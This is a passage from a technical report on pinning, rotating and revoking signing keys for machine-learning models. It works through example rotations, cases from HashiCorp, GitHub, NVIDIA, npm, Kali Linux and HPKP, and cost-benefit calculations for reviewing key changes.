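| Namespace | `example-lab/` | `example-lab/` | `example-lab/` |
| Fingerprint | `4f1c…` | `4f1c…` | `c83d…` |
| Valid-from | 10 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 | 4 June 2026 |
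| Valid-to | 30 September 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 31 May 2028 |
| Approver | R. Silva | L. Chen | L. Chen |
| Evidence | Call to contract number | Notice of 4 May; call of 3 June | Cross-signed notice; call of 3 June; signed random text |

The dates control when the import job may admit new versions without human approval. Versions it has already admitted keep running from their digest pins. After the update, the job imports version 5 from quarantine and runs the company's usual security scans, because approving a key doesn't approve everything signed with it. On 1 July the platform team gives the job a test file signed with the old key, confirms that the job rejects it, and closes the ticket.

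The company could have avoided the alert by handling the notice in May and approving the new key with a valid-from date of 1 June. Publishers' notices should therefore go to a shared address that the security team reads.

The overlap in June lets the company receive fixes for version 4, but a thief who has stolen either key could use it during that time. Publishers who can't control when their users update often need a longer overlap. GitHub (2026) announced in April that the key file for its Linux command-line packages contained both the current key and its replacement, with the current one expiring on 5 September. That gave users about five months to install the new file. A company that manages its own pins needs the overlap only while the publisher still signs with the old key.

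### An emergency rotation from alert to closure

Suppose the same company pins `a92e…` for `small-startup/`. On 14 September 2026 the import job finds version 1.3, signed with an unknown key, `61fb…`. According to a notice on the hub, somebody stole the old key. The engineer on call suspends `a92e…` within minutes because the notice is enough reason to do that, though not to approve `61fb…`.

Barker and Barker include a suspended state so that an organisation can investigate before it commits to a full replacement. They add that relying on any signature from the key may be unwise while a theft is suspected. The investigator therefore lists every version the company has imported under `a92e…`: version 1.0 on 3 March, 1.1 on 15 July and 1.2 on 2 September.

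The investigator calls the number saved when the company first approved the publisher. The start-up's technical director confirms the theft and says an intruder had access to the signing machine from 20 August. A statement signed with the old key would prove nothing. The approver asks for a second confirmation, so a start-up engineer whom the company has met joins a video call and reads out the new key's fingerprint.

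The company imported version 1.2 after the intruder got in, so the platform team rolls back to 1.1. During the call, the start-up compares the digest of its offline copy of 1.2 with the digest the company stored, and they match. The company had received the real version 1.2, but it won't use 1.2 again until it has a new signature and the start-up has checked that the intruder didn't alter the model before its release.

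| Field | Before | After: old key | After: new key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Public hub | Public hub | Public hub |
| Namespace | `small-startup/` | `small-startup/` | `small-startup/` |
| Fingerprint | `a92e…` | `a92e…` (revoked) | `61fb…` |
| Valid-from | 12 January 2026 | 12 January 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Valid-to | 31 December 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 15 September 2027 |
| Approver | R. Silva | L. Chen | L. Chen |
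| Evidence | Call to saved number | Call of 14 September | Call of 14 September; video call of 16 September |

The platform team backdates the old key's last day to 19 August, the day before the intruder gained access. If the team used 14 September, the intruder's signatures from almost four weeks would count as valid. The company keeps the revoked row so that nobody approves the same key again by mistake. Barker and Barker likewise recommend marking the records of a retired key and forbid registering a compromised key again.

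By 21 September the start-up has finished its check and signed versions 1.0 to 1.2 with the new key. The import job verifies the new signatures, confirms that the digests haven't changed, and lets version 1.2 return to service. The investigator asks other teams whether they copied any version from the start-up by another route, then closes the ticket.

Working all this out during an emergency is slow. The NIST draft calls for a written recovery plan that states whom to notify, who will act, and how to get a new key, along with an inventory of keys. A consumer's plan also needs to list which machines run models from each publisher.

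### Models signed with the old key

After a planned rotation, old signatures stay valid. The publisher stops signing with the old private key and should destroy it, but consumers can keep the public key to check earlier releases. Barker and Barker suggest that the public key may remain in use for several years after the private key is retired.

If a team asks to import an older version for the first time after the key's valid-to date, a person should handle the request. The signature is still good evidence as long as nobody stole the key, and the investigator can compare the version's digest with the publisher's list of past releases. The company shouldn't extend the date, because the job would then admit new models signed with the retired key.

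After a theft, the consumer has to show that a signature already existed before the thief could have made it. Let $c$ be the earliest time the thief could have used the key, and let $u$ be the earliest time at which a trusted record shows the signature existing. The consumer can rely on the signature only if

$$u < c.$$

Barker and Barker give the example of a message that arrives on day 1, signed with a key that somebody steals on day 15. The receiver can still have confidence in the message if they had it before day 15. In the start-up example, $u$ is 3 March for version 1.0 and 15 July for 1.1, according to the company's import log. Both dates are before 20 August. For version 1.2, $u$ is 2 September, so its old signature fails the test.

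The signer's own date doesn't prove when a signature was made, just as it doesn't in a cross-signature. An earlier NIST draft on signature timing (2008) proposed using timestamps from a trusted authority or data supplied by the verifier. The authority signs a statement that it saw a certain hash at a certain time. For keyless signatures, a transparency log entry can also show when the signature was made, if the consumer trusts the log's clock and history.

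The import log is good evidence only if nobody can rewrite it. Barker and Barker warn that the receiver or someone else might have obtained the key and later altered the message. A company that might have to convince an auditor should have an outside service timestamp its records, or store copies where the platform team can't edit them.

Timestamps also let a publisher revoke a key sooner. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) describes how the company responded when CircleCI, a build service, told customers to replace all their stored secrets. HashiCorp revoked its Windows signing key on 5 January 2023, the day after the alert. Programs already signed with that key kept working because their timestamps showed they were signed before the revocation.

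HashiCorp's Apple programs would have stopped at their next launch once it revoked the certificate. It delayed that until 24 April to give users time to download new copies, and delayed revoking its Linux key until the same day. This kept users' programs running, but a thief with either key could still have used it during those three months. HashiCorp had found no sign of unauthorised access, and said it would revoke the keys earlier if it suspected misuse.

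### HashiCorp's exposed key in 2021

HashiCorp's response two years earlier shows how a publisher can revoke a key and re-sign its old releases. An intruder altered a script from Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests cover, so that it could send secrets from customers' build systems to an outside server. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) says the secrets at risk included the GPG private key for its product releases, which its build system held in an environment variable.

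The intruder had access from 31 January to 1 April 2021. Codecov disclosed the breach on 15 April. By 22 April, HashiCorp had revoked the old key, published a new one, re-signed most existing releases and told the public. A consumer who learned of the theft on 22 April would have had to question any signature first seen during the previous 81 days.

HashiCorp first checked that its releases were genuine, using logs, storage records and comparisons with known-good copies. Checking first mattered because signing an altered file with the new key would have made it look trustworthy again. HashiCorp found no evidence of malicious changes or of anyone using the stolen key, although a thief could have signed something for a single target without the company seeing it.

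The key signed text files that list the SHA-256 hash of each download, so HashiCorp could re-sign a release by signing its list again, without changing the programs. Any customer who had stored a download's hash could check that the file was still the same.

OMS allows the same approach for models, because its signatures are detached. The publisher can sign the manifest again and upload only the new signature file instead of a hundred gigabytes of weights. It should still compare the stored weights with a known-good copy, which means reading them. If a consumer verifies the new signature and finds that the digests match those it already approved, it doesn't need to repeat its security scans.

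Formats that store signatures inside the file make this harder. InfluxData's *Package Signing Key Rotation* (2025) notes that re-signing an RPM package, a common Linux format, changes its checksum. A digest pin on the whole package would fail even though the program inside had not changed. InfluxData avoids the problem by adding new signing subkeys under one primary key.

Customers who checked HashiCorp's downloads by hand had to switch to the new fingerprint. Terraform, which automatically verifies the plug-ins it downloads, needed an update to use the new key. HashiCorp released the updates on 26 April, four days after announcing the revocation. A company that stores its pins in its own configuration can change them without waiting for a software update.

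HashiCorp's notice gave the old and new fingerprints, the cause of the exposure and the dates of the intrusion. That covers most of what Barker and Barker want in a revocation notice, and the intrusion dates let customers set $c$. HashiCorp also told customers to download only from its official site, but customers worried about that site needed other evidence. The exposure didn't affect HashiCorp's separate keys for Windows and macOS, so users of those systems could also check that a new download carried a valid platform signature.

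HashiCorp re-signed "the majority" of its existing releases, according to the notice's timeline, so a customer with an older release might find no new signature for it. If the customer had recorded the digest before 31 January, it could keep the release. Otherwise it would have to ask HashiCorp for the correct hash or move to a newer version.

### When the company re-signs models itself

Most teams can skip this work if an internal registry's import job re-signs approved models, as in the private Sigstore setup described earlier. The job can also re-sign the publisher's manifest with an ordinary company key, once any change to the publisher's key has been approved.

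The registry should keep the publisher's signature beside the company's, along with a link to the approval ticket. CoSAI suggests that organisations that consume models and then produce their own should include the information they have verified in the new signed claims. If a publisher later reports a stolen key, the company can find which models depended on it. Without the original signatures, the company would know only that its own import job had accepted the models.

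Re-signing also creates a single point of failure. If servers trust only the company key, signatures no longer distinguish one publisher's models from another's, so a thief with that key and write access to the registry can replace any publisher's models. In the earlier example, a stolen company key would work in all 12 namespaces.

CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that poor storage permissions or inadequate signing could let an insider alter model weights undetected. It recommends strict access controls and logs that reveal tampering. The company's signature doesn't protect against storage administrators who can also use the signing key.

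A company can reduce the damage in several ways:

- It can keep the key in a hardware device that signs on request but never releases the key. A thief who takes over the import job could still ask for signatures, so the device should accept requests only for digests on a list that two people have approved.
- It can give each environment its own key, so that a key for research servers doesn't work in production.
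- It can have a second team verify stored models against the original publishers' signatures, using its own copy of the binding table.
- It can require servers to check two signatures, one from the import job and one from the security team. Losing either key would then stop new deployments, so each team needs a backup.

If somebody steals the company key, every server needs a new pin and every approved model needs a new signature. Barker and Barker describe a similar problem with the top key of a certificate system, which everyone who relies on it has to replace, usually through expensive physical procedures. They conclude that the expense may justify elaborate precautions beforehand. For models, a protected list of approved digests makes recovery much faster, because the company can check each stored model against the list and sign its manifest again. Without the list, it would have to go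 back to each publisher's original signature, which many of its models may never have had.

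## What has happened when pinned keys changed?

No model publisher seems to have publicly documented replacing the key it signs models with. NVIDIA's NGC catalogue is the most likely place for this to have happened, but no reports of a key change there have surfaced. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that NVIDIA has never changed its key, because users who follow its instructions would download a new certificate without noticing. Most model-signing keys are also new. NVIDIA's was in use by March 2025, and NIST guidance allows signing keys to be used for one to three years.

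The evidence therefore has to come from other software whose users store keys. GitHub, NVIDIA, npm and Kali Linux have all replaced a key that many users had stored, each for a different reason.

### GitHub's exposed SSH key

An SSH server proves its identity with a host key, which users' programs normally pin on first use.

At about 05:00 UTC on 24 March 2023, GitHub replaced its RSA SSH host key because the private key had briefly appeared in a public repository. GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) says the company had no reason to think anyone had misused it. But anyone who had copied the private key could have impersonated GitHub, so keeping the old key in use during a transition would have been dangerous.

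Users who had saved the old key saw SSH's standard warning, which includes the line "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!" A real attack would have produced the same warning. Some users may have seen the new key as early as 02:30 UTC, when it briefly appeared during preparations. GitHub's other two host keys stayed the same, so people who used those noticed nothing.

To recover, users had to delete the old key and add the new one. GitHub published the new fingerprint and a command that fetched its keys over HTTPS. The website was a reasonable second channel because it didn't depend on the exposed key. But a user who only deleted the old key and reconnected would have been relying on trust on first use again.

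One Perl developer asked a mailing list whether GitHub had really changed its key or he was being attacked. Mottram (2023), in *Re*, replied within minutes with a link to GitHub's notice. Automated jobs failed because nobody was there to check the new key. Johnson's *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* (2023) announced the change on an Argonne National Laboratory mailing list, and one person who replied had received more than 100 emails about failed jobs.

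In GitHub's own build service, the standard step for downloading source code could also fail when used with an SSH key. GitHub updated the supported versions of the step, but users who had pinned the step to an exact commit had to update it themselves, because their pinned version still contained the old host key.

Organisations that managed the key centrally could fix many machines at once. The hosting company Flying Circus (2023) searched all its customers' virtual machines for the old key that same day and planned to replace it for them. Wikimedia's *Github has changed their ssh RSA host key* records that one engineer uploaded a one-line change to the stored key and another merged it.

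### NVIDIA's CUDA repositories

GitHub had an urgent reason to change its key, but NVIDIA gave users almost no notice even for what it called a rotation. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its graphics processors, and much machine-learning software depends on it. NVIDIA's *Updating the CUDA Linux GPG Repository Key* says the company began changing the key for its Linux packages on 27 April 2022 to keep the repositories secure and reliable. A topic list on NVIDIA's forum dates the notice to the same day.

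Machines without the new key could no longer install or update CUDA packages. Container builds also failed, because many teams install software on top of NVIDIA's container images, and the older images contained the old key. On some Ubuntu clusters, containers that set up the graphics driver failed to start. One user on NVIDIA's forum said the outage had halted their work.

NVIDIA fixed the images by publishing new ones under the existing names. Teams that downloaded an image again by name got the new key, but any team that had pinned the image's digest would have kept getting the old image with the old key.

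NVIDIA's repair, a package that installed the key and tied it to the CUDA repository with APT's `signed-by` option, caused new errors. If a machine already had an entry for that repository without the option, the two entries conflicted and APT could not read its list of sources. Users reported this on NVIDIA's forum within two days, and NVIDIA staff told them to delete the older entry.

NVIDIA had also re-signed its RPM packages, which changed their checksums, while its download network was still serving 48 outdated metadata files. Untampered packages could therefore fail the checksum comparison. One user's installer warned that accepting such a file could lead to "a system compromise", but let the user accept it by typing the first four characters of its checksum.

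Some of the advice was risky. NVIDIA told users of RPM systems to accept the new key when prompted, without giving a fingerprint to compare. In the NVIDIA forum thread *GPG error*, a user shared commands that fetched the new key over unencrypted HTTP, so an attacker on the network could have substituted a different key. NVIDIA also told users to remove the old key, although some users had local repositories that still needed it.

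The disruption has no clear end date because each machine and script needed its own repair. On 21 June, eight weeks after the change, frazier (2022), in *nvidia-fs*, was still correcting a test script at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu.

### npm's new key and Corepack

Corepack downloads tools such as pnpm and Yarn from the npm registry and checks npm's signatures on them. It came with Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Corepack's developers had built npm's key into the program, so when that key changed, users had to wait for a software release.

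On 29 January 2025, npm's old key expired and npm began signing new packages with a new one. Existing copies of Corepack contained only the old key, so they stopped with the error "Cannot find matching keyid". npm had also left the old key off its public list by mistake and soon restored it. MikeMcC399 (2025) pointed out in *Saveguards for keyid mismatch* that restoring it couldn't repair Corepack, because the program still lacked the new key.

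Even unchanged projects broke. anatawa12 (2025) asked for Corepack to stop looking up a tool's latest version when a project had already specified a version, because a failed lookup stopped the whole program.

MikeMcC399 asked whether npm gave notice of key changes. A developer answering for npm said npm shouldn't need to, and recommended that Corepack fetch the current keys from the registry. A Corepack maintainer objected that this would defeat the purpose of the check, since an attacker impersonating the registry could supply the keys too. npm's own client avoids the problem by getting its keys through TUF, though it falls back to the registry if TUF fails.

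npm couldn't estimate how often it would change keys in future. MikeMcC399 found the old key's signature on a 12-year-old release and concluded that npm had used the key all that time. But npm's *about registry signatures* describes a migration from an earlier type of signature, so npm probably re-signed its old releases later with a younger key.

Corepack's developers quickly released a version with the new key, but most users got Corepack with Node.js and had to wait for a Node.js release that included the new version. *Node.js LTS rollout of minimum Corepack 0.31.0?* (MikeMcC399, 2025) gives the release dates.

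| Node.js line | Release with the new key | Days after npm's change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 30 January 2025 | 1 |
| 22 | 11 February 2025 | 13 |
| 18 | 20 February 2025 | 22 |
| 20 | 13 March 2025 | 43 |

Fixing cloud build services and container images took longer because they needed the new Node.js releases first. Many users updated Corepack separately, and its downloads rose about tenfold.

Others switched off the check by setting `COREPACK_INTEGRITY_KEYS` to 0. Xuanwo did this for Apache OpenDAL, a data-access library, in *ci*, and left a comment to remove the setting once Node.js was upgraded. Vercel warned in *“Cannot Find Matching Keyid” Errors or “Corepack/PNPM Not Found” on GitHub Actions* (2025) that this workaround bypassed important security.

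Users had safer ways to get builds running. Chatwoot, a customer-support project, replaced the failed signature check by pinning the checksum of the pnpm version it wanted. According to Corepack's manual, the setting also accepts custom keys, so users could confirm npm's new key and add it while leaving the check on.

### Kali Linux's lost key

The team behind Kali Linux, a distribution for security testing, lost access to its repository's signing key in April 2025. The team says it created a new key and froze the repository from 18 April, which gave it some time to warn users before updates failed. Once releases resumed with the new key, existing systems would reject them and keep their old package lists, so users would stop receiving security fixes until they installed the new key.

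Kali's notice gave users a one-line command that downloaded the new keyring directly into the system's folder of trusted keys. Kali suggested checking the file's checksum only after this step, "as a matter of good practice". The checksum was on Kali's own website, so an intruder who controlled the website and the download server could have replaced both the file and its checksum.

As further evidence, Kali said several of its developers had signed the new key. These signatures helped users who already had those developers' keys from a trusted source. For anyone else, the developers' names on a public key server were weak evidence, because an attacker can create a key with any name.

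In May, a user asked Kali Linux (2025) for a statement signed with both the old and new keys. A Kali manager replied with a link to the announcement. Such a statement would have been better evidence, but Kali couldn't make one because it no longer had the old key.

Kali kept the old key in its new keyring, and argued that it would have removed and revoked the key if somebody had stolen it. The team believed the key had not been stolen, but it might not know about every copy. Anyone who has a copy could still sign packages that Kali systems accept, until the key expires in February 2027.

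Kali also released new installation images with the new keyring, but these didn't help people who kept using old images. U.S. Cyber Range's *Kali Signing Key Fix* says its environments from before May 2025 can't install updates without a repair. Neglected systems are likely to have similar errors again, since Kali extends or replaces its key every two to three years.

### HTTP Public Key Pinning

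In all four cases, users could eventually fix the problem on their own machines. Web browsers once supported a kind of pin that was much harder for users to fix, and people often cite it as an argument against pinning in general.

Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for almost any website. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, obtained a false certificate for Google's sites. Chrome had pins for those sites built in, and a user in Iran reported the resulting warning. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), standardised in 2015 as RFC 7469, let other websites request similar protection:

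1. The website sent the browser a list of public key hashes and the number of seconds to remember them.
2. The browser checked that at least one hash matched a key in the site's current certificate chain, and that at least one didn't. The unmatched hash was meant to belong to a backup key.
3. The browser saved the list.
4. On later visits, the browser refused the connection unless the site's chain contained a key on the list.

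If $C$ is the set of keys in the current chain and $P$ is the set of pinned keys, the browser saved the list only if

$$C \cap P \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P \setminus C \neq \emptyset.$$

On a later visit with chain $C'$, it connected only if $C' \cap P \neq \emptyset$.

A website that lost both its current and backup keys could lock out returning visitors until their browsers' saved lists of keys expired. It couldn't send them a corrected list, because the browsers refused the connection before reading it. New visitors had no saved list and could still connect, so the operator might not notice the problem at first. *Smashing Magazine*, a web design publication, locked out returning readers this way in 2016 after changing its certificate.

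An attacker could also lock visitors out deliberately. In 2016, security researchers Bryant Zadegan and Ryan Lester described an attack they called RansomPKP. An intruder takes over a web server, gets a valid certificate for a new key, and sends visitors a list containing only the intruder's own keys. The intruder then removes the keys from the server and demands payment for them. Even after the owner regains control, those visitors can't connect unless the site uses one of the intruder's keys. The attack worked against sites that had never used HPKP.

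Few sites adopted HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP). Security researcher Scott Helme scanned the million most popular websites in August 2016 and found 375 using it. When Chris Palmer of Google proposed removing HPKP from Chrome in 2017, he cited the low adoption, the difficulty of choosing pins that would keep working, and the risks of lockouts and hostile pins, although he knew of no hostile pinning in practice. Chrome removed it in 2019 and Firefox disabled it in 2020. Browsers now rely more on public certificate logs, which can expose a false certificate but don't give each site a way to block one.

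HPKP's failure is weaker evidence against a company's own binding table. Under HPKP, the website set the pin, but visitors' browsers stored it, usually without the visitors knowing it existed. A company that pins a model publisher's key can edit its own table as soon as it has confirmed a new key. An intruder with write access to the registry can't use that access to change the table, so the ransom attack fails unless the company's software automatically accepts pin updates from the registry.

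A company may still struggle to confirm a new key if the publisher has lost the old one and recorded no backup. And if a company ships software with pins built in, its customers may have to wait for an update when a key changes, as Corepack's users did. The comparison with HPKP is most useful for these built-in pins, where the people who set them aren't the ones who bear the consequences.

### Do people check changed keys?

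Repairing a pin protects a company only if somebody checks the new key first. Most of the research on these checks covers SSH and messaging apps, where people have done them poorly.

Peter Gutmann's *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (2011) answers its title question with "No". It relies on administrators' experience of whether users contacted them to check a key. The article can't give a reliable percentage, because it isn't a controlled experiment and users could have checked keys without contacting an administrator.

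*When SIGNAL Hits the Fan* (Schröder, Huber and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated attack on 28 computer science students using the messaging app Signal. Twenty-one of them failed to compare keys correctly with the person they were talking to. The researchers blamed usability problems and participants' incomplete understanding of the check. The sample was small, but these participants probably knew more about computers than most users.

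People are much more likely to complete a key check when they learn why it matters. *Is That You, Alice?* (Vaziripour et al., 2017) studied 36 pairs of people using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. In the first phase, participants learned about possible threats, and on average 14% found and completed the key check. In the second, they also learned why the check mattered, and the success rate rose to 79%. But the check took too long for everyday use, and it wasn't clear that participants understood what it protected them from.

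People also make mistakes when they do compare fingerprints. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, Tan and colleagues (2017) gave 661 participants fingerprints in several formats, including text and pictures, and simulated an attack that used a similar but incorrect fingerprint. The attack succeeded against 6% of participants with the best format and 72% with the worst. A company can avoid much of this risk by typing or pasting the confirmed fingerprint into a program that compares every character.

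Administrators with a procedure have several advantages over these users. Checking the key is their job, whereas a messaging user just wants to send a message. They can call a number saved before the change and have a second person repeat the check. If a digest pin keeps the old model running, they also have time to investigate.

Technical knowledge alone may not be enough. In *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2019), Ukrop and colleagues asked 75 people at an IT industry conference to assess certificate errors. Participants trusted some faulty certificates too much, and better error messages improved their judgement. Developers may also switch off a check when it stops their builds, as the OpenDAL change shows.

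Nobody seems to have measured how often administrators using a two-person procedure approve a false key. Wikimedia's and Flying Circus's responses show that a central team can act quickly, but the key change was genuine, so a careless team that accepted the new key without checking would have got the same result. A proper test would send administrators both genuine and false key changes, count how many false ones they approved, and measure how long they delayed the genuine ones.

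### What the cases have in common

| Case | Why the key changed | Notice before the first errors | Where old keys remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2023 | Exposed | None | Users' machines and pinned build steps |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | Rotation | Same day | Container images and scripts |
| npm, 2025 | Expired | None | Copies of Corepack |
| Kali, 2025 | Lost | A few days at most | Installed systems and old images |

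NVIDIA and npm had the best chance to avoid disruption because neither reported an emergency. A publisher can announce a new key and give users time to install it before signing anything with that key alone. *2022 Linux Agent Key Rotation* announced that Datadog's keys would change in April, before the old ones reached the end of their life in June. Some installation methods already trusted the new key, but other users had to import it by hand.

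An overlap helps only if users receive the new key before they need it. npm meant to keep listing its old key but signed new packages only with the new one, so Corepack still failed. Since Node.js took 43 days to deliver the new key to every supported release line, npm would have needed to publish the key at least six weeks before using it. A model publisher could also upload two OMS signature files for each release during the overlap, one from each key. Consumers who had approved only the old key could then keep verifying new releases while they checked the new key.

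The old and new keys can't overlap after a theft or loss, so consumers have to find and replace every copy of the old key quickly. Digest pins protected Chatwoot's build, but they can make this harder, because pinning a container image or build step by digest also preserves any publisher key stored inside it. Replacing keys is easier if the binding table is kept outside these images and each job reads the current version when it starts.

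If the table is still out of date when a release is urgent, people will look for a way around the check. Corepack's setting turned off signature checks for every tool it downloaded, and OpenDAL relied on somebody remembering to turn them back on. A company can reduce this risk by limiting each exception to one model digest and making it expire automatically.

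## Should a key change block, warn or pass automatically?

A company has to decide in advance what its import job does with an unfamiliar key. The job can accept any new key that comes with a valid signature, refuse every new key until somebody approves it, or do something in between. This choice largely determines how often people have a reason to bypass the check. The table compares five policies, assuming that models already in use keep running from their digest pins, so an "outage" usually means that a new version arrives late.

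| Policy | Attack it stops | Outage it risks | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any validly signed new key | Altered files with a broken or missing signature | None from key changes | None |
| Warn and continue | None in time, though somebody may find an attack sooner | None | Reading warnings, and cleaning up after a real attack |
| Accept if cross-signed | New keys from anyone who lacks the old key | New versions wait if the publisher lost the old key or doesn't cross-sign | Reviewing changes that lack a cross-signature |
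| Accept after a waiting period | Attacks that somebody reports during the wait | New versions arrive late, including urgent fixes | Watching for reports |
| Block until approved | New keys that the reviewer recognises as hostile | New versions wait for a reviewer | Reviewing every change |

If key changes pass automatically, the company effectively has no key pin. A warning is only a little better, because a malicious model may do its damage before anybody reads the message.

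Warnings help while a company is testing new rules. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, the manual for a tool that checks container images, suggests using them during a rollout. But a temporary setting can easily become permanent. Mirantis' *Container images signing and validation* describes a cloud product that uses the same tool and, by default, only warns about untrusted images.

The case for accepting cross-signed keys automatically is fairly strong. A thief who has the old key can already get past the pin without a new one. Accepting a new key that the thief has cross-signed mainly adds the risk that the company will still trust it after the publisher revokes the old one. The import job can reduce this risk by emailing the publisher's saved contact address whenever it accepts a key, so the real publisher can object. For now the policy would save little work, since the usual model-signing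 procedures don't produce cross-signatures.

### Waiting periods

The internet's domain name system (DNS) combines cross-signing with a waiting period. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, and many of them check signatures on the answers, starting from a single root key. StJohns (2007), in *Trust Anchor Update*, specifies how a resolver can learn a new key automatically:

1. The owner adds the new key to a published list and signs the list with the old key.
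2. The resolver sees the new key and starts a timer, usually of 30 days.
3. It keeps checking the list, and accepts the new key if it is still there when the timer ends.
4. The owner starts signing with the new key and later revokes the old one.

If a thief uses a stolen key to sign a list that includes a new key, the owner has 30 days to notice the addition and revoke the stolen key. The owner needs another trusted key to continue, which is why the IESG, which approves internet standards, describes the protection as covering the compromise of all but one of the keys.

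The root key has changed twice under this system. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recounts that the operators postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 because some resolvers seemed to have only the old key. For the second, they published the new key in January 2025 and began signing with it 21 months later, on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (JPRS, 2026) reports that the change went as planned, although ICANN, which coordinates the root, was still assessing reports of affected systems. In practice, even a 30-day timer needs a much longer overlap. Hardaker, who worked out the safe timing for such changes, calls this overlap "much longer than intuition would suggest".

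The Root.cz news article *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* (in Czech) warned that a DNS resolver can miss the new root key if it loses its stored state during a migration or update. A model import job that starts on a clean machine could fail in the same way, because it would lose its timer on every run and never accept the new key. The company should therefore record in the binding table the date it first saw each key.

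Waiting probably works less well for models than for the DNS root, because it depends on somebody noticing the attack. Many engineers watch the root key, but a small publisher may rarely look at its own page on a hub. An attacker could also publish a harmless model under the new key, wait 30 days, and then release a malicious version. To guard against this, the company would have to delay each new version as well as each new key.

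### When review pays for itself

Let $n$ be the number of key changes a year, $w$ the cost of reviewing one, $p$ the proportion that are hostile, $d$ the chance that review catches a hostile change, and $L$ the loss if it gets through. Compared with accepting every validly signed key, review pays for itself if

$$n w < (n p) \cdot d \cdot L.$$

The left side is the yearly cost of review. The right side is the number of hostile changes a year, times the chance of catching each one, times the loss avoided by catching it.

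The following inputs are invented. A company pins 40 keys, and each publisher changes its key every two years, so there are 20 changes a year. Each review takes 2 hours at $100 an hour, so reviewing every change costs $4,000 a year. If 1 change in 1,000 is hostile, the company faces 0.02 hostile changes a year. Reviewers who catch 70% of them stop 0.014 a year. Review therefore pays if a compromise would cost more than $4,000 / 0.014, or about $286,000.

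The number of changes appears on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels, leaving $L > w/(pd)$. A company with 400 keys has the same break-even point as one with 40 if the same proportion of changes is hostile.

Delay can cost more than the reviewers' time. Suppose each review delays a new model by two days, and each day of delay costs $500 in lost benefit. Each key change then costs $1,200, instead of $200 for the reviewers' time alone.

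| Hostile changes | Break-even loss, reviewers' time only | Break-even loss, with delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $29,000 | $171,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $286,000 | $1.7 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.9 million | $17 million |

The hostile rate matters most, and a company can't learn it from its own records. If a company handled 20 changes a year for ten years without an attack, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range, and that assumes the company would have recognised an attack. The cost of delay is easier to control. If publishers' notices let the company review 15 of the 20 changes before the new models arrive, only five cause a delay, and the break-even loss in the middle row falls from $1.7 million to about $643,000.

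Focusing reviewers' time on the changes most likely to be attacks also helps. Suppose publishers start to cross-sign, so that 16 of the 20 yearly changes carry a valid cross-signature. Suppose also that only one in five hostile changes carries one, because most attackers don't have the old key.

| Changes reviewed | Review cost a year | Hostile changes caught a year | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
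| 4 without a cross-signature | $800 | 0.0112 | $71,000 |
| 16 with a cross-signature | $3,200 | 0.0028 | $1.1 million |

On these figures, almost any company should review the four key changes that lack a cross-signature. Reviewing the other 16 makes sense only for models that could cause serious damage.

### Alarm fatigue

The 70% catch rate is probably the least stable number in the calculation. With 20 changes a year and 1 in 1,000 hostile, an approver would see a real attack about once every 50 years. Somebody who approved every key without checking it would be right 99.9% of the time and would probably never learn that this was dangerous.

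Even a careful reviewer will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose the review flags 70% of hostile changes and also 5% of honest ones, for instance because a publisher's website shows an outdated fingerprint. The chance that a flagged change is hostile is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.7}{0.001 \times 0.7 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.4\%.$$

About 71 of every 72 suspicious changes would be legitimate. The reviewer would investigate roughly one false alarm a year, and after several of these might start explaining mismatches away. If that habit reduced the share of malicious changes caught to 10%, the break-even loss would rise from $286,000 to $2 million, assuming each review still took two hours.

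Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to change this, because every uneventful approval makes them less careful. The company can do more by reducing the number of key changes that people must review and by planting fake ones. If the security team sends two fake changes a year through the normal process, they will make up 2 of the 22 alerts, or about 9%. Reviewers then have a reason to expect a bad key, and the company gradually learns how often they catch one. The extra reviews cost $400 a year.

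### How often should publishers change keys?

Frequent rotation limits how long a stolen key works. If a thief copies a key at a random point in a two-year cycle and nobody notices, the key will work for another year on average. With a three-month cycle, it will work for about six weeks. This assumes that consumers remove the old key promptly and that the thief can't steal the next one in the same way.

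But each consumer has to approve every rotation. Attackers have no reason to attack more often because publishers change keys more often, so the number of hostile changes in this table stays at 0.02 a year.

| Rotation | Changes a year for 40 keys | Review cost a year | Average remaining life of a stolen key | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 years | 20 | $4,000 | 1 year | $286,000 |
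| Every year | 40 | $8,000 | 6 months | $571,000 |
| Every 3 months | 160 | $32,000 | 6 weeks | $2.3 million |

If publishers rotated their keys quarterly, reviewers would get three alerts a week, almost all for legitimate changes, and would probably catch a smaller share of the malicious ones. A publisher that wants short-lived keys can spare consumers from re-approving each one by putting the keys under its own certificate authority, a TUF root or a keyless identity. Consumers don't control the publisher's schedule, but they often have some choice about what to pin.

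Very rare rotation causes problems too, because nobody practises it. The operators of the DNS root planned to change its key every three years, but changed it in 2018 and 2026. Wessels and Arends say that before the 2018 change, they had to contact software developers who had neglected to add the new key to their programs. For a key that people use directly, rotation every one to two years seems a reasonable compromise and fits the NIST guidance.

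### What pnpm's settings show

Package managers have begun to block suspicious releases automatically. pnpm, the JavaScript tool whose users Corepack's failure affected, introduced two relevant settings in 2025.

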